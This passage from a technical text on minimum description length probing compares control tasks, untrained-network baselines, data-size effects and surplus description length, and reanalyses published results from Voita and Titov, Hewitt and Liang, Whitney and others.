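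The disagreement comes entirely from the control. Between layers 1 and 2, the real code becomes 20% longer, which should count against layer 2, but the control code becomes 39% longer, so the ratio rises. A layer can improve its ratio or selectivity by making words harder to identify, without encoding parts of speech any better.

Hewitt and Liang had found the same pattern with accuracy. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2, but its selectivity was lower on layer 1 (26.0) than on layer 2 (31.4). They suggest that the higher accuracy at layer 1 may come from easier access to word identity, a useful clue to part of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, Hewitt adds that the numbers are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it.

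Whether word identity is a legitimate clue depends on the research question. The codelength of the real tags is the right measure of how easily a later component could read parts of speech from a layer, whichever clues the probe uses. When a researcher asks whether the network has worked out the part of speech from context, a low control score helps rule out the possibility that the probe relies on word identity. Neither selectivity nor the ratio is a good overall score for a layer, and a study that reports either should also report the two numbers used to calculate it.

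### How large a probe each task needs

The variational code also prunes the probe, because the prior Voita and Titov use can remove whole neurons. All probes in the table below started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The last column gives the number of weights between the remaining neurons, including those to the 45 outputs.

| Layer and tags | Inputs left | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Weights left |
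|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, real | 406 | 33 | 49 | 17,000 |
| 0, control | 427 | 214 | 137 | 127,000 |
| 1, real | 664 | 55 | 35 | 40,000 |
| 1, control | 824 | 272 | 260 | 307,000 |
| 2, real | 750 | 75 | 41 | 61,000 |
| 2, control | 815 | 308 | 481 | 421,000 |

At each layer, the control probe keeps about seven times as many weights as the real one. This is true even at layer 0, where the control accuracy is higher, and it supports Voita and Titov's explanation that the extra accuracy requires a more complicated probe.

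The size of the pruned probe is a poor way to rank layers, though. The smallest of the six probes is the one for the real tags at layer 0, which have the longest code of the three real tasks. That probe is small because there is little more to extract from a vector without context, and most of the codelength comes from labels the probe cannot predict.

The pruned probe is also larger than it needs to be. Hewitt and Liang reached 97.2% accuracy at layer 1 with two hidden layers of ten units each, while pruning left 55 and 35 units. The number of remaining weights also overstates how much information they hold. The entire variational code for the real tags at layer 1, including the labels, is 85 kilobits, which leaves at most 2.2 bits for each of the 40,000 weights.

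### Ten probe settings and five seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment using probes with one and two hidden layers, each with 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task in eight of the ten settings, all except the two with 50 units, and they call accuracy "wrong" in those eight. The code for the real task was shorter than the code for the control task in every setting, at every layer and with both methods.

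They conclude that codelength is stable across settings and accuracy is not. The ranges over the ten settings give a more complicated picture.

| Layer | Real accuracy, % | Control accuracy, % | Real online code, kilobits | Control online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5–93.7 | 92.7–97.2 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 97.0–97.3 | 75.0–89.4 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

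Both measures are stable on the real tags: accuracy varies by at most 0.3 points and online codelength by about 10%, and both rank layer 1 ahead of layer 2 in all ten settings. Neither measure is stable on the control tags, where the longest code at each layer is about one and a half times the shortest. The order of real and control tags by codelength still stays the same, because the gap between them is too wide for large changes in the control code to reverse it. The two accuracies at layer 0 are close enough for their order to change.

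The ratio of control to real codelength therefore depends on the probe as much as selectivity does. With the online code at layer 0, the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 2.7 and reaches 2 only for probes with 100 units or fewer. A ratio means little unless the study also reports the probe's size.

When Voita and Titov shrank both of the probe's hidden layers from 1,000 units to 50, the probe lost 97% of its weights. At layer 1, the online code for the control tags grew from 515 to 781 kilobits, while the code for the real tags fell slightly, from 96 to 93. The probe evidently needs few of those weights to predict the real tags but many to predict the control tags. The variational code for the control tags stayed at 470 kilobits with 1,000, 500 and 250 units, presumably because pruning removes the surplus anyway, and rose to 605 only when the probe started with 50.

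The results from five random seeds are clearer evidence against accuracy, because the ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed between seeds when measured by accuracy but not when measured by codelength. The two published accuracy gaps, 0.17 and 0.10 percentage points, are only about 96 and 57 words in a test set of 56,684. The codelength gap in the main results is 19 kilobits.

Part of this advantage has little to do with description length. A codelength uses the probabilities the probes gave to nearly a million labels, while test accuracy uses only whether each of 56,684 predictions was right. Test loss also uses probabilities and might separate the layers nearly as well. Comparing codelength with test loss over the same seeds would show how much of the stability comes from accounting for the probe's complexity.

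### Fitting the control to the shortcut

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures one shortcut, the memorisation of word types. For other kinds of data, researchers must identify which shortcut a probe could use and design a control task to measure it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls. Its probes are trained on hidden states from a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They predict which states let the model recover the right answer when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The first control gives every position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang do for every word. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's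 success rate and removes everything else.

The study measures selectivity with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, and averaged 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so position alone cannot explain what those probes detect.

A probe can learn fixed labels if it has enough capacity and can identify the position, so its score on this control measures how easily it can take that shortcut. No probe, however large, can learn shuffled labels in a way that carries over to new data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs for three artificial tasks, with ten shuffles and three model seeds. Accuracy on the shuffled labels stayed at the level that position alone allows, for example between 49.8%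 and 50.2% on a task with a baseline of 50%. The shuffled-label control is useful for catching mistakes in the experiment, but it cannot show whether a probe is too large, because any probe should pass it.

Codelengths work with both kinds of control. With fixed random labels, the codelength measures how many bits the shortcut takes. With labels shuffled across the whole dataset, the codelength should be no shorter than the class-frequency code, apart from a few bits by chance. If it is clearly shorter, the probe has seen labels that Bob would not yet have, and the researcher should look for the leak before trusting the codelength of the real labels.

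## Checking the result against untrained networks

Besides randomising the labels, as a control task does, researchers can keep the real labels and randomise the network's weights. If the labels take as few bits to send with the random network as with the trained one, training can't explain the short code. Random networks are a demanding baseline because even random layers mix information about the surrounding words into each representation.

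### What random weights preserve

An LSTM combines each word's vector with a running state that depends on the words before it. Even when the weights are random, different contexts tend to produce different vectors, so each representation contains scrambled information about the neighbouring words. A probe with enough labelled examples can learn to use this information. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) point out in *Analyzing analytical methods* that engineers have long used this effect in speech recognition and computer vision by passing a signal through a fixed random network and training only a second model on its output.

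Zhang and Bowman measured how much context a single LSTM state retains by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from it, choosing among about 1,000 moderately common words. The probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one.

Random context also helps with real labels. For part-of-speech tagging, the probes scored 90.2% on the untrained embedding layer, about the same as giving each word its most frequent tag, and 93.7% on the random layer above it. The improvement was larger for supertags, 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 85.4%, about two thirds of the way to the best trained network's 93.1%.

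With only 1% of the training sentences, however, the part-of-speech result reversed. Probes scored 79.1% on the random embeddings and 74.5% on the layer above. A probe trained on few examples can't decode the context, which then acts as noise. Since the online code includes the losses of probes trained on small blocks, it should penalize random layers more than the accuracy of a fully trained probe does.

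Newer networks can also give a high baseline. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that probes on an untrained language model scored 0.86 to 0.89 on numerical tasks, while probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. The test pairs reused individual numbers from the training pairs, so the probes could learn a value for each number without the network comparing the numbers.

### Seven tasks on one or two spans

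*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of tasks called edge probing. The probe receives the representations of one or two spans of text and predicts a label for the span or for the relation between the two. For example, it might label "Disney" as an organisation, or predict whether "the followers" and "they" refer to the same people. It receives no other part of the sentence, so any information about the surrounding words must come from the representations.

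"What do you learn from context?" uses an untrained baseline that keeps ELMo's trained word layer (layer 0) and replaces all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. A square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so this scrambles information fairly gently. The random network did significantly better than layer 0 alone, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement over layer 0.

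Voita and Titov repeated the comparison using codelengths on seven of these tasks, four of which are shown in the table. The part-of-speech labels come from a different, larger corpus than in the control-task experiment, so the codelengths are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Property and ELMo layer | Accuracy, trained / random, % | Variational code, trained / random, kilobits | Online code, trained / random, kilobits |
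|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, layer 0 | 91.3 | 483 | 462 |
| Part of speech, layer 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Part of speech, layer 2 | 97.5 / 95.7 | 252 / 273 | 216 / 294 |
| Phrase types, layer 0 | 75.9 | 1,181 | 1,149 |
| Phrase types, layer 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Phrase types, layer 2 | 85.1 / 77.6 | 719 / 875 | 680 / 1,074 |
| Dependencies, layer 0 | 80.9 | 158 | 175 |
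| Dependencies, layer 1 | 94.0 / 90.3 | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 |
| Dependencies, layer 2 | 92.8 / 90.4 | 94 / 103 | 82 / 106 |
| Coreference, layer 0 | 89.9 | 57.4 | 60 |
| Coreference, layer 1 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

Phrase types (constituents) show the effect of training most clearly. With the online code, encoding the labels takes 1,149 kilobits at the embedding layer, 1,081 at the first random layer and 570 at the first trained layer. Compared with the embedding layer, the random layer therefore saves 68 kilobits and the trained layer saves 579. For part of speech, the random layer saves 168 kilobits, compared with 270 for the trained layer.

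Accuracy also distinguishes the trained network from the untrained one in this experiment. It is at least 1.5 percentage points higher for the trained network on all seven tasks and at both upper layers. But the increase in codelength without training can make the difference easier to see when both accuracies are high and close together.

### Exceptions to the general claims

Voita and Titov draw several general conclusions from these results, and most have exceptions in their own table. For example, they state that even random contextual layers are better than embeddings alone under both codes. This holds on every task with the variational code, but it fails for coreference with the online code, where the labels take 65 kilobits with either random layer and 60 with the embeddings.

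Random layers can make information harder to extract. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes linear probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's representations of their names. The probes explained about 45% of the variance at the embedding layer, but about 38% after the same embeddings passed through randomised layers.

Voita and Titov also report longer codes for the random network than for the trained one in 27 of the 28 comparisons across tasks, layers and codes. The exception is the variational code for coreference at layer 2, which is 2.5 kilobits longer for the trained network. The trained network has higher accuracy and a shorter online code in this case, so the variational result may reflect a poorly fitted probe rather than a worse representation.

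Another claim, which Voita repeats in her blog post, is that the trained network's layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all tasks. This holds for the variational code, but the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 for named entities and relations. Accuracy is also higher at layer 2 on those two tasks.

The random network's two layers, by contrast, have almost identical codelengths. Voita and Titov explain that without a training objective, nothing makes the representations change from layer to layer. But in Zhang and Bowman's experiments, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 93.7% at the first random layer to 90.5% at the second. They used a different architecture and drew the weights from a uniform distribution, and either difference could explain the drop.

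### How much of the gain needs training

The broadest claim is that the gain from context is at least twice as large for the trained network as for the random one. Voita and Titov measure this gain as the increase in compression over layer 0. With the online code, the claim clearly fails only for dependencies at layer 2, though the ratio for part of speech at that layer is almost exactly two. With the variational code, it fails at layer 1 for part of speech and dependencies, and at layer 2 for every task except named entities and relations. For dependencies at layer 2, compression is 7.1 with the embeddings (layer 0), 10.8 with the random network and 11.9 with the trained one, so training raises the gain only from 3.7 to 4.8.

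Measuring the gain in compression also makes training look more important than it does in bits. Suppose the uniform code takes 1,200 bits, and the labels take 600 bits with the embeddings, 300 with a random layer and 200 with a trained one. Compression rises from 2 to 4 with random context and to 6 with trained context, so training appears to double the gain. But Alice saves 300 bits with the random layer and 400 with the trained one, so random context already provides three quarters of the saving. A better measure is the share

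(L_embeddings − L_random) / (L_embeddings − L_trained),

where each L is a codelength. The same calculation works for accuracy, with the signs reversed. The next table gives these shares for layer 1, calculated from Voita and Titov's published figures.

| Property | Share by accuracy, % | Share by variational code, % | Share by online code, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 68 | 77 | 62 |
| Phrase types | 16 | 53 | 12 |
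| Dependencies | 72 | 71 | 68 |
| Named entities | 44 | 46 | 38 |
| Semantic roles | 31 | 57 | 9 |
| Coreference | 27 | 41 | below 0 |
| Relations | 69 | 51 | 58 |

Training at least doubles the saving in bits on four of the seven tasks with the online code, but on only two with the variational code. Random layers provide well over half of the saving for part of speech and dependencies under either code, so a short codelength on those tasks is weak evidence of what the upper layers learned in training.

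The online share is lower than the accuracy share on every task, as expected if probes need many labels to use random context. The two measures otherwise give similar results for which tasks depend most on training.

The two codes disagree most on coreference, then semantic roles and phrase types, mainly because of the random network. For phrase types, the random network's online code is 23% longer than its variational code, whereas the trained network's is 5% shorter. Slow learning in the early blocks can't be the whole explanation, because even the standard probe trained on all the labels gained only 1.7 points of accuracy from random context. The training settings may matter more, since the standard probe used dropout and stopped early, while the variational probe used no dropout and trained for at least 200 epochs. If so, part of the effect of network training measured with the online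 code comes from using a probe poorly suited to random representations.

### Would a better test set be enough?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that random networks often score well because test items repeat spans from the training data, which lets the probe answer from memory. They compared BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with fully randomised copies on 17 datasets, then removed the test items that a probe could answer from memory. On the Penn Treebank, a probe with one hidden layer scored 84.3% on BERT and 48.8% on its random copy after this filtering. The scores before filtering were about 97% and 83%, calculated from the drops they report. They conclude that ordinary accuracy can reveal the effect of training and that MDL probes may be unnecessary for large datasets.

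Their filter removed 97% of the Penn Treebank test words. About the same share of words in such a test set also occur in the training data, so the remaining 1,600 or so are probably mostly new words. Accuracy on new words is useful to know, but it measures how well a probe generalises to unfamiliar vocabulary, not how easily it can learn the labels of the whole corpus.

They also object on theoretical grounds that if every parameter of a probe adds about ½ log₂ n bits, the model part depends only on the size of the probe and the dataset, so it can't distinguish a trained network from a random one. However, that formula describes well-behaved models with plenty of data. In the control-task experiment, the same probe had a model part several times larger for random tags than for real ones, although the number of labels was the same. In practice, though, a researcher who only wants to know whether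 training made a difference can still often find out from accuracy on a carefully chosen test set.

### Building the baseline

The random network should keep the trained network's embeddings. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effects of training the embeddings and training the layers above them. In Zhang and Bowman's results with 1% of the training sentences, the bidirectional language model trained on the most text scored 89.7% at the embedding layer, compared with 79.1% for random embeddings. With a fully random baseline, a reader would wrongly attribute that 10.6-point difference to training the contextual layers.

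*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses a suitable design for Transformers, the architecture of most current language models. It keeps the trained input embeddings and final normalisation, and replaces the parameters in between with random draws. The standard deviation of these draws is adjustable and usually defaults to 0.02. A probing study should report the value it used, since a different value may preserve more or less of the context.

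One random network isn't enough for this check, especially when the gaps are small. Zhang and Bowman's two random networks differed by 0.1 points in part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer with all the training data, but by 1.1 points on supertags with 1% of that data. Voita and Titov report a single codelength for each random layer, with no measure of spread, so readers can't tell whether the 2.5-kilobit reversal on coreference is more than chance.

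*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a simple test that also works for codelengths. If m of B random networks give a code at least as short as the trained network's, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 fully random copies of BERT and 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers passed this test for part of speech. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already available from the word vectors and survives random layers. A p-value doesn't measure the size of the gain, so a report also needs to include the codelengths.

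The probe, its block schedule and its training procedure must be the same for every network. Chrupała and colleagues found that the probing setup can determine whether training the network appears to matter. In a network that matches spoken captions to images, probes that predicted speech sounds from a few milliseconds of activity showed only a small difference between the trained and untrained versions. The difference was clear when the probes used activity pooled over the whole utterance.

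A study should then report the codelengths for the embeddings and the trained network, along with the mean and spread of the codelengths for the random networks. The reduction in codelength from the embeddings to the trained network shows how much context helps, and the random networks show how much of that reduction is possible without training the contextual layers.

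## Deciding how much labelled data to use

A codelength applies to a dataset of a particular size, and adding labels can change which of two representations has the shorter code. This is Whitney and colleagues' main objection to MDL probing. A comparison on a small dataset ranks the representations but doesn't show whether a larger dataset would reverse the ranking.

### How a ranking reverses

Adding labels can reverse the ranking of representations B and C from the worked example. After 1,600 labels, C has the shorter code, at 1,100 bits against B's 1,180. If the researcher adds another 1,600 labels, and the probes encode them at their final losses of 0.2 bits per label for B and 0.6 for C, B's total grows to 1,500 bits and C's to 2,060.

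| Labels sent | Loss in latest block, B / C | Total for B, bits | Total for C, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 380 | 260 |
| 400 | 1.4 / 0.6 | 660 | 380 |
| 800 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 980 | 620 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 / 0.6 | 1,180 | 1,100 |
| 3,200 | 0.20 / 0.6 | 1,500 | 2,060 |

With 800 training labels, the probe on B predicts much better than the probe on C. But by then B's code is 360 bits longer than C's, and it takes another 1,000 labels to make up the difference. B therefore overtakes C on held-out loss well before it does on codelength.

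The crossing point is easy to calculate once both learning curves have flattened. With the fixed model part that Marty and colleagues assume, the codelengths are 860 + 0.2n bits for B and 140 + 0.6n for C, and they are equal at

n = (860 − 140) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 1,800 labels.

A larger difference in model parts delays the crossing, and a larger difference in final loss brings it forward.

### A noisy copy against the raw data

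The reversal is certain in Whitney and colleagues' parity example. The label is whether a random string of d zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones in particular positions. One representation is the raw string. The other is a single digit, a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α.

A probe trained on the noisy copy reaches its best possible accuracy, 1 − α, almost immediately, but one trained on the raw string can only guess until it has seen about d examples, after which it can find the exact rule using linear algebra. The chance that n examples are too few is below 2^(−(n−d)), so d + 10 examples are nearly always enough.

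With the raw data, if a new string is a sum of earlier ones (adding digit by digit and ignoring carries), its label follows from theirs and takes no bits. Otherwise both labels are equally likely, and Alice sends one bit. At most d strings are not sums of earlier ones, so the code for the raw data never exceeds d bits, however many labels she sends. With the noisy copy, every label takes as many bits as the entropy of the copy's errors, which is 0.469 bits if α is 0.1. If d is 1,000, the noisy copy has the shorter code up to about 2,130 labels, and the raw data has the shorter code from then on. At 10,000 labels, the noisy copy takes 4,690 bits and the raw data takes 1,000.

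The crossing would come later with gradient descent, which may need far more examples to find the rule. Mutual information favours the raw data at every size because it assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner.

### Reversals in real experiments

Whitney and colleagues also found reversals in practice. They repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with Voita and Titov's code and probe, averaging over four random seeds.

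| ELMo layer | Codelength, 461 labels | Held-out loss, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels | Held-out loss, 474,838 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 0.75 | 92,403 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 0.74 | 52,649 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 0.87 | 65,469 | 0.09 |

The word layer (layer 0) has the shortest code with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838. This is probably because layer 0 gives a word the same vector every time, so a probe can recognise a common word after very few examples. In the upper layers, the vector also varies with the context, which helps only once the probe has learned to use that variation.

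Layer 1 probably overtook layer 0 within the first few thousand labels, less than 1% of the dataset. At 461 labels, the probe on layer 1 was already predicting slightly better than the probe on layer 0, so layer 0's lead of 125 was about to shrink. At the final difference of 0.09 per label, 1,400 more labels would cancel that lead.

The paper defines codelengths in nats, but these totals are probably in bits. Voita and Titov report 173 kilobits for layer 0 with all 950,028 labels, which is about 177,000 bits at 1,024 bits per kilobit. Subtracting 92,403 bits leaves 0.18 bits for each remaining label, close to the loss of 0.17 in the table. If the 92,403 were in nats, only 0.06 nats would be left for each remaining label. The ranking is the same in either unit.

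The MNIST experiment, whose totals are consistent with nats, compared three representations of handwritten digits: raw pixels, an autoencoder's vectors, and the last hidden layer of a network trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With 60 labelled images, the autoencoder had the shortest code, at 94 nats, compared with 123 for the CIFAR network and 147 for the pixels. The uniform code takes 138 nats, so the pixels gave no compression. With 31,936 images, the CIFAR network had by far the shortest code, at 2,165 nats, compared with 4,898 for the autoencoder and 5,002 for the pixels.

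The ranking was close to reversing a second time, because the autoencoder's held-out loss was already 0.03 nats per image higher than the pixels'. At that rate, the pixels would overtake the autoencoder after about 3,400 more images.

In recent probing studies that use other scores, the ranking of models can also change with the amount of labelled data. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on six language models with between 90 and 900 labelled examples. With 90 examples, the probe on Qwen3-4B had the highest AUROC (0.894, against 0.882 for the larger Qwen3-14B). With 900 examples, Qwen3-14B led with 0.957, against 0.948 for Qwen3-4B.

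One representation's lead over another is much better evidence about a model if it persists as the training data grows than if it was measured at only one size. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, studied models that generate human movement by removing noise in steps, producing an estimate of the finished motion at each step. The study tested whether the models' internal layers contain physical information that this estimate lacks. A pilot with 64 prompts, 12 of them held out, suggested that they do. With 250 prompts and equally well-tuned probes, the layers' advantage disappeared for balance and flight but remained for the speed at which a jumping body falls. For that speed, in one of the models, the layer led at every training size, and from 100 prompts on, adding it to the estimate consistently raised R² (the share of variance explained)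 by about 0.08.

### Is the dependence a flaw?

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) offers a case for letting the score depend on the amount of data. It argues that ordinary mutual information gives unintuitive results because it assumes that the true distribution is known. It instead measures what an agent with limited background knowledge can learn, and proposes this measure as a formal account of ease of extraction. In this framework, more data can add information and processing an input can help. On this view, it makes little sense to call a property easy to extract without stating how much the learner already knows.

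Perez and colleagues found a practical advantage in including small training sets. They studied HotpotQA, a set of questions written to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and measured whether answers to simpler subquestions shortened the code. They did, but for a pretrained model the benefit shrank again once the loss became low. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why some earlier studies, which tested only fully trained models, found little benefit from breaking questions down.

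Whitney and colleagues accept that the right measure depends on the purpose. If only a fixed set of labels will ever be available, they think held-out performance at that size may be a reasonable guide. But a ranking of representations found at one size may not hold at others.

### Fixing the quality instead of the size

Whitney and colleagues' two measures with a target loss, which compare effort at equal quality, also remove the dependence on dataset size. Let ε be the target and L(i) the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on i labels, averaged over random training sets. The measures are

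ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε,

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), with i running from 0 upwards.

The sum starts at i = 1, which leaves out the label Alice sends before any training. The surplus stops growing once the learning curve stays below the target. For a target of 0.3 bits per label, B's surplus is 740 bits with either 1,600 or 3,200 labels in the dataset.

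The target has to be somewhat above the best achievable loss, because otherwise the surplus can grow without limit as examples are added. Whitney and colleagues first define the surplus relative to the conditional entropy of the label given the original input and describe it as bounded, but it isn't always. If a representation has discarded information about the label, its loss stays above this baseline and the surplus keeps growing. Even if the representation keeps all that information, each parameter of a well-behaved model adds ½ log₂ n bits, which also increases without limit as the number of examples n grows.

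To estimate either measure, a researcher trains probes on 10 to 20 training-set sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with several random seeds at each. For the surplus, the researcher multiplies the excess loss at each size by the number of labels added to reach the next size, as in a block-wise online code. If the loss never reaches the target, the result is only a lower bound.

These lower bounds prevent some premature conclusions. With 461 part-of-speech labels and a target of 0.1, none of the ELMo layers reached the target. Their surpluses were known only to be at least 479, 529 and 562, so the layers could not be ranked. With 474,838 labels, layer 1 had a surplus of 2,765 and layer 2 had 7,070. Layer 0 had still not reached the target, and its surplus was at least 40,883.

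A lower bound can also leave a comparison undecided on a large dataset. On MNIST, with a target of 0.1 nats, the CIFAR network needed 3,395 images and had a surplus of 261 nats. But the autoencoder's lower bound was below the surplus for the pixels, so either of those two could have the smaller surplus. In the worked example, C's lower bound of 620 bits after 1,600 labels is too low to show whether its surplus is larger than B's. After 3,200 labels, the lower bound is 1,100 bits, which is high enough to show that C's surplus is larger.

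The published numbers are rough. Each sample complexity is the first size tested at which the loss was below the target, so the true value may lie anywhere between that size and the previous one tested. The part-of-speech surpluses also aren't fully consistent with the codelengths. On any one learning curve, the surplus and the codelength can differ by at most ε times the number of labels, a limit of 47,484 here, but the published figures differ by 49,883 for layer 1 and 58,399 for layer 2.

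Whitney and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter procedure, which trains on K independent datasets and accepts a surplus as final only if the last estimated loss is at most half the target. But this procedure requires far too much data to be practical. If losses are capped at 1 bit, guaranteeing a surplus to within 100 bits with 95% confidence takes about 1,400 datasets of 1,600 labels each, or over two million labels. In their experiments, they instead drew repeated samples from a single dataset.

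### Who chooses the target?

Fixing ε removes the dependence on dataset size, but makes the ranking depend on ε. With a target of 0.7 bits per label, C needs 100 labels and has a surplus of 130 bits, while B needs 800 labels and has a surplus of 420 bits. With a target of 0.3, B reaches the target and C never does. The advantage of the new measures is that researchers have to state their choice of ε, whereas the size of a dataset often depends on how much annotators happened to label.

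For an application, the target can come from the design requirements. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an object detector that is good enough if it is right in 80% of video frames. For research, they suggest using the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data. That loss is achievable in principle, but a small probe may be unable to reach it from a particular representation.

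Probing studies rarely have such a natural target, and a small change in the target can change which layers succeed. At ELMo's layers 1 and 2, the final losses were 0.08 and 0.09, just below the target of 0.1. Layer 2 would have failed with a target of 0.085, and all three layers would have succeeded with a target of 0.2. Reporting results for several targets, or the whole curve, is therefore safer. Both measures still depend on the probe and how it is trained.

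Excess description length, Donoway and colleagues' name for the model part measured with held-out loss, requires no target, can be computed for a dataset of any size, and is never larger than the surplus above the best achievable loss. But it doesn't penalise a poor final probe. If test losses equal the final losses in the example, the excess is 860 bits for B and 140 for C at both 1,600 and 3,200 labels, so C looks better regardless of the amount of data. The measure is useful for studying effort, but it can't replace a target when the final probes differ in quality.

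### How many examples make a comparison reliable?

A ranking can also be wrong by chance at the size tested. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) offer a way to plan for this. A researcher first runs a small pilot study and measures the difference in accuracy between two probes. The researcher then uses a bound from learning theory to find a training-set size at which each probe's accuracy should be within half that difference of its best possible value, so that the two accuracies can't change places.

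For a linear probe on BERT's 768-number vectors, Zhu and colleagues' formula gives about 384/g² training examples, where g is the difference in accuracy. A difference of 10 percentage points requires 38,400 examples, and a difference of 2 points requires 960,000. They add a validation set and a test set, each a quarter the size of the training set.

These numbers are a rule of thumb rather than a guarantee, because the formula contains a counting error. Zhu and colleagues assume that each of the probe's 769 weights can take 2³² values, and conclude that there are 2³² × 769 possible probes. The correct number is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹, which would make the same bound require over 350 times as many examples.

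Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that far fewer labelled examples are enough in practice. They measured statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and aimed for at least 0.8. When they compared BERT with GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context, on predicting the tense of a sentence, 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples were enough, but a quarter as many were not. The formula gave recommended training set sizes between 158,000 and 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot. They attribute this variation to pilot probes that had trained badly.

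A very small difference between probes needs a separate check. On the task of detecting whether two words in a sentence have been swapped, a linear probe and a small nonlinear one differed by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The formula gave a required sample size of up to 7.8 million examples, and even 65,536 training examples were not enough to separate the probes reliably. Zhu and colleagues treat such a comparison as having no real difference, and recommend repeating the pilot on several subsamples before deciding to collect more data.

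The method assumes that the difference between two encoders in the pilot is close to the eventual difference. This assumption fails when their learning curves have different shapes. On predicting sentence length, BERT and an older sentence encoder differed by 6.5 points in the smallest pilot and 19.6 in the largest, so the recommended dataset size fell from 95,000 examples to 10,000. If the curves crossed, the wrong encoder could even look better in the pilot.

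For online codelengths, Zhu and colleagues' bound is looser by a factor proportional to n/t₁, which is 1,000 if the first block is 0.1% of the data, and this makes it too loose to help with planning. Recomputing the codelength with the data in different random orders gives a more useful measure of uncertainty. If five orders put C ahead of B by 60, 95, 70, 110 and 65 bits at 1,600 labels, the mean lead is 80 bits and its standard error is about 10. C's lead at that size is then unlikely to be due to the order alone, although it will disappear after 200 more labels. The standard error doesn't include variation from the choice of texts to label, because every order uses the same texts.

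### A procedure for reporting the size

Online coding already gives a researcher most of the numbers needed to check for reversals, because the running total at the end of each block is the codelength of the smaller dataset encoded so far.

1. Compute the running totals for every representation with the same block boundaries and the same random orders.
2. Plot the difference between two representations' totals against the number of labels, with its standard error. The difference is easier to read than the totals, which both keep growing. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, draw such a graph for a collection of medical images. It shows that a linear probe on a pretrained network had the shorter code at first, but that a network trained from scratch overtook it after about 150,000 examples.
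3. Mark every size at which the difference changes sign. If it is within the noise over some range, report a tie there.
4. Compare the losses in the last block. If the representation with the shorter code also has the lower loss, more data will widen its lead unless the learning curves cross again. If it has the higher loss, divide its lead in bits by the difference in loss per label to estimate how many more labels would reverse the order. This estimate becomes unreliable if either curve is still falling steeply.
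5. If a reversal seems close and more labels are affordable, collect enough to pass it. If the labels are for an application with a fixed budget, use the ranking at that budget.
6. State the range of sizes with the ranking. For the worked example, the result would be that C has the shorter code from 200 labels to about 1,800, and B from there to at least 3,200.

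## Choosing the probe family and its prior

Before Alice sends the first label, she and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training settings and, for the variational code, the prior. The codelength doesn't include the bits needed to specify these choices, but they affect its length, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two representations.

### The bits that describe the learning algorithm

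Perez and colleagues treat these choices, which they call the learning algorithm, as part of Alice's message, but the codelengths they report cover only the labels. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, give the complete bound:

L_online(D; T) + K(T) ≥ K(D).

Here D is the dataset (in probing, the labels), T is the learning algorithm, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. In probing, the program can read the representations. Elmoznino and colleagues treat K(T) as roughly zero when T is a short program, such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks.

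Whether K(T) is small enough to ignore depends on the dataset. Suppose the instructions for training a probe take 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits. That is about 4% of the 96 kilobits needed to encode the part-of-speech labels using ELMo's first layer, but almost half of the 8.8 kilobits needed for relations at the same layer. K(T) also depends on the programming language, since 500 bytes would be enough only if the language came with a library for training neural networks.

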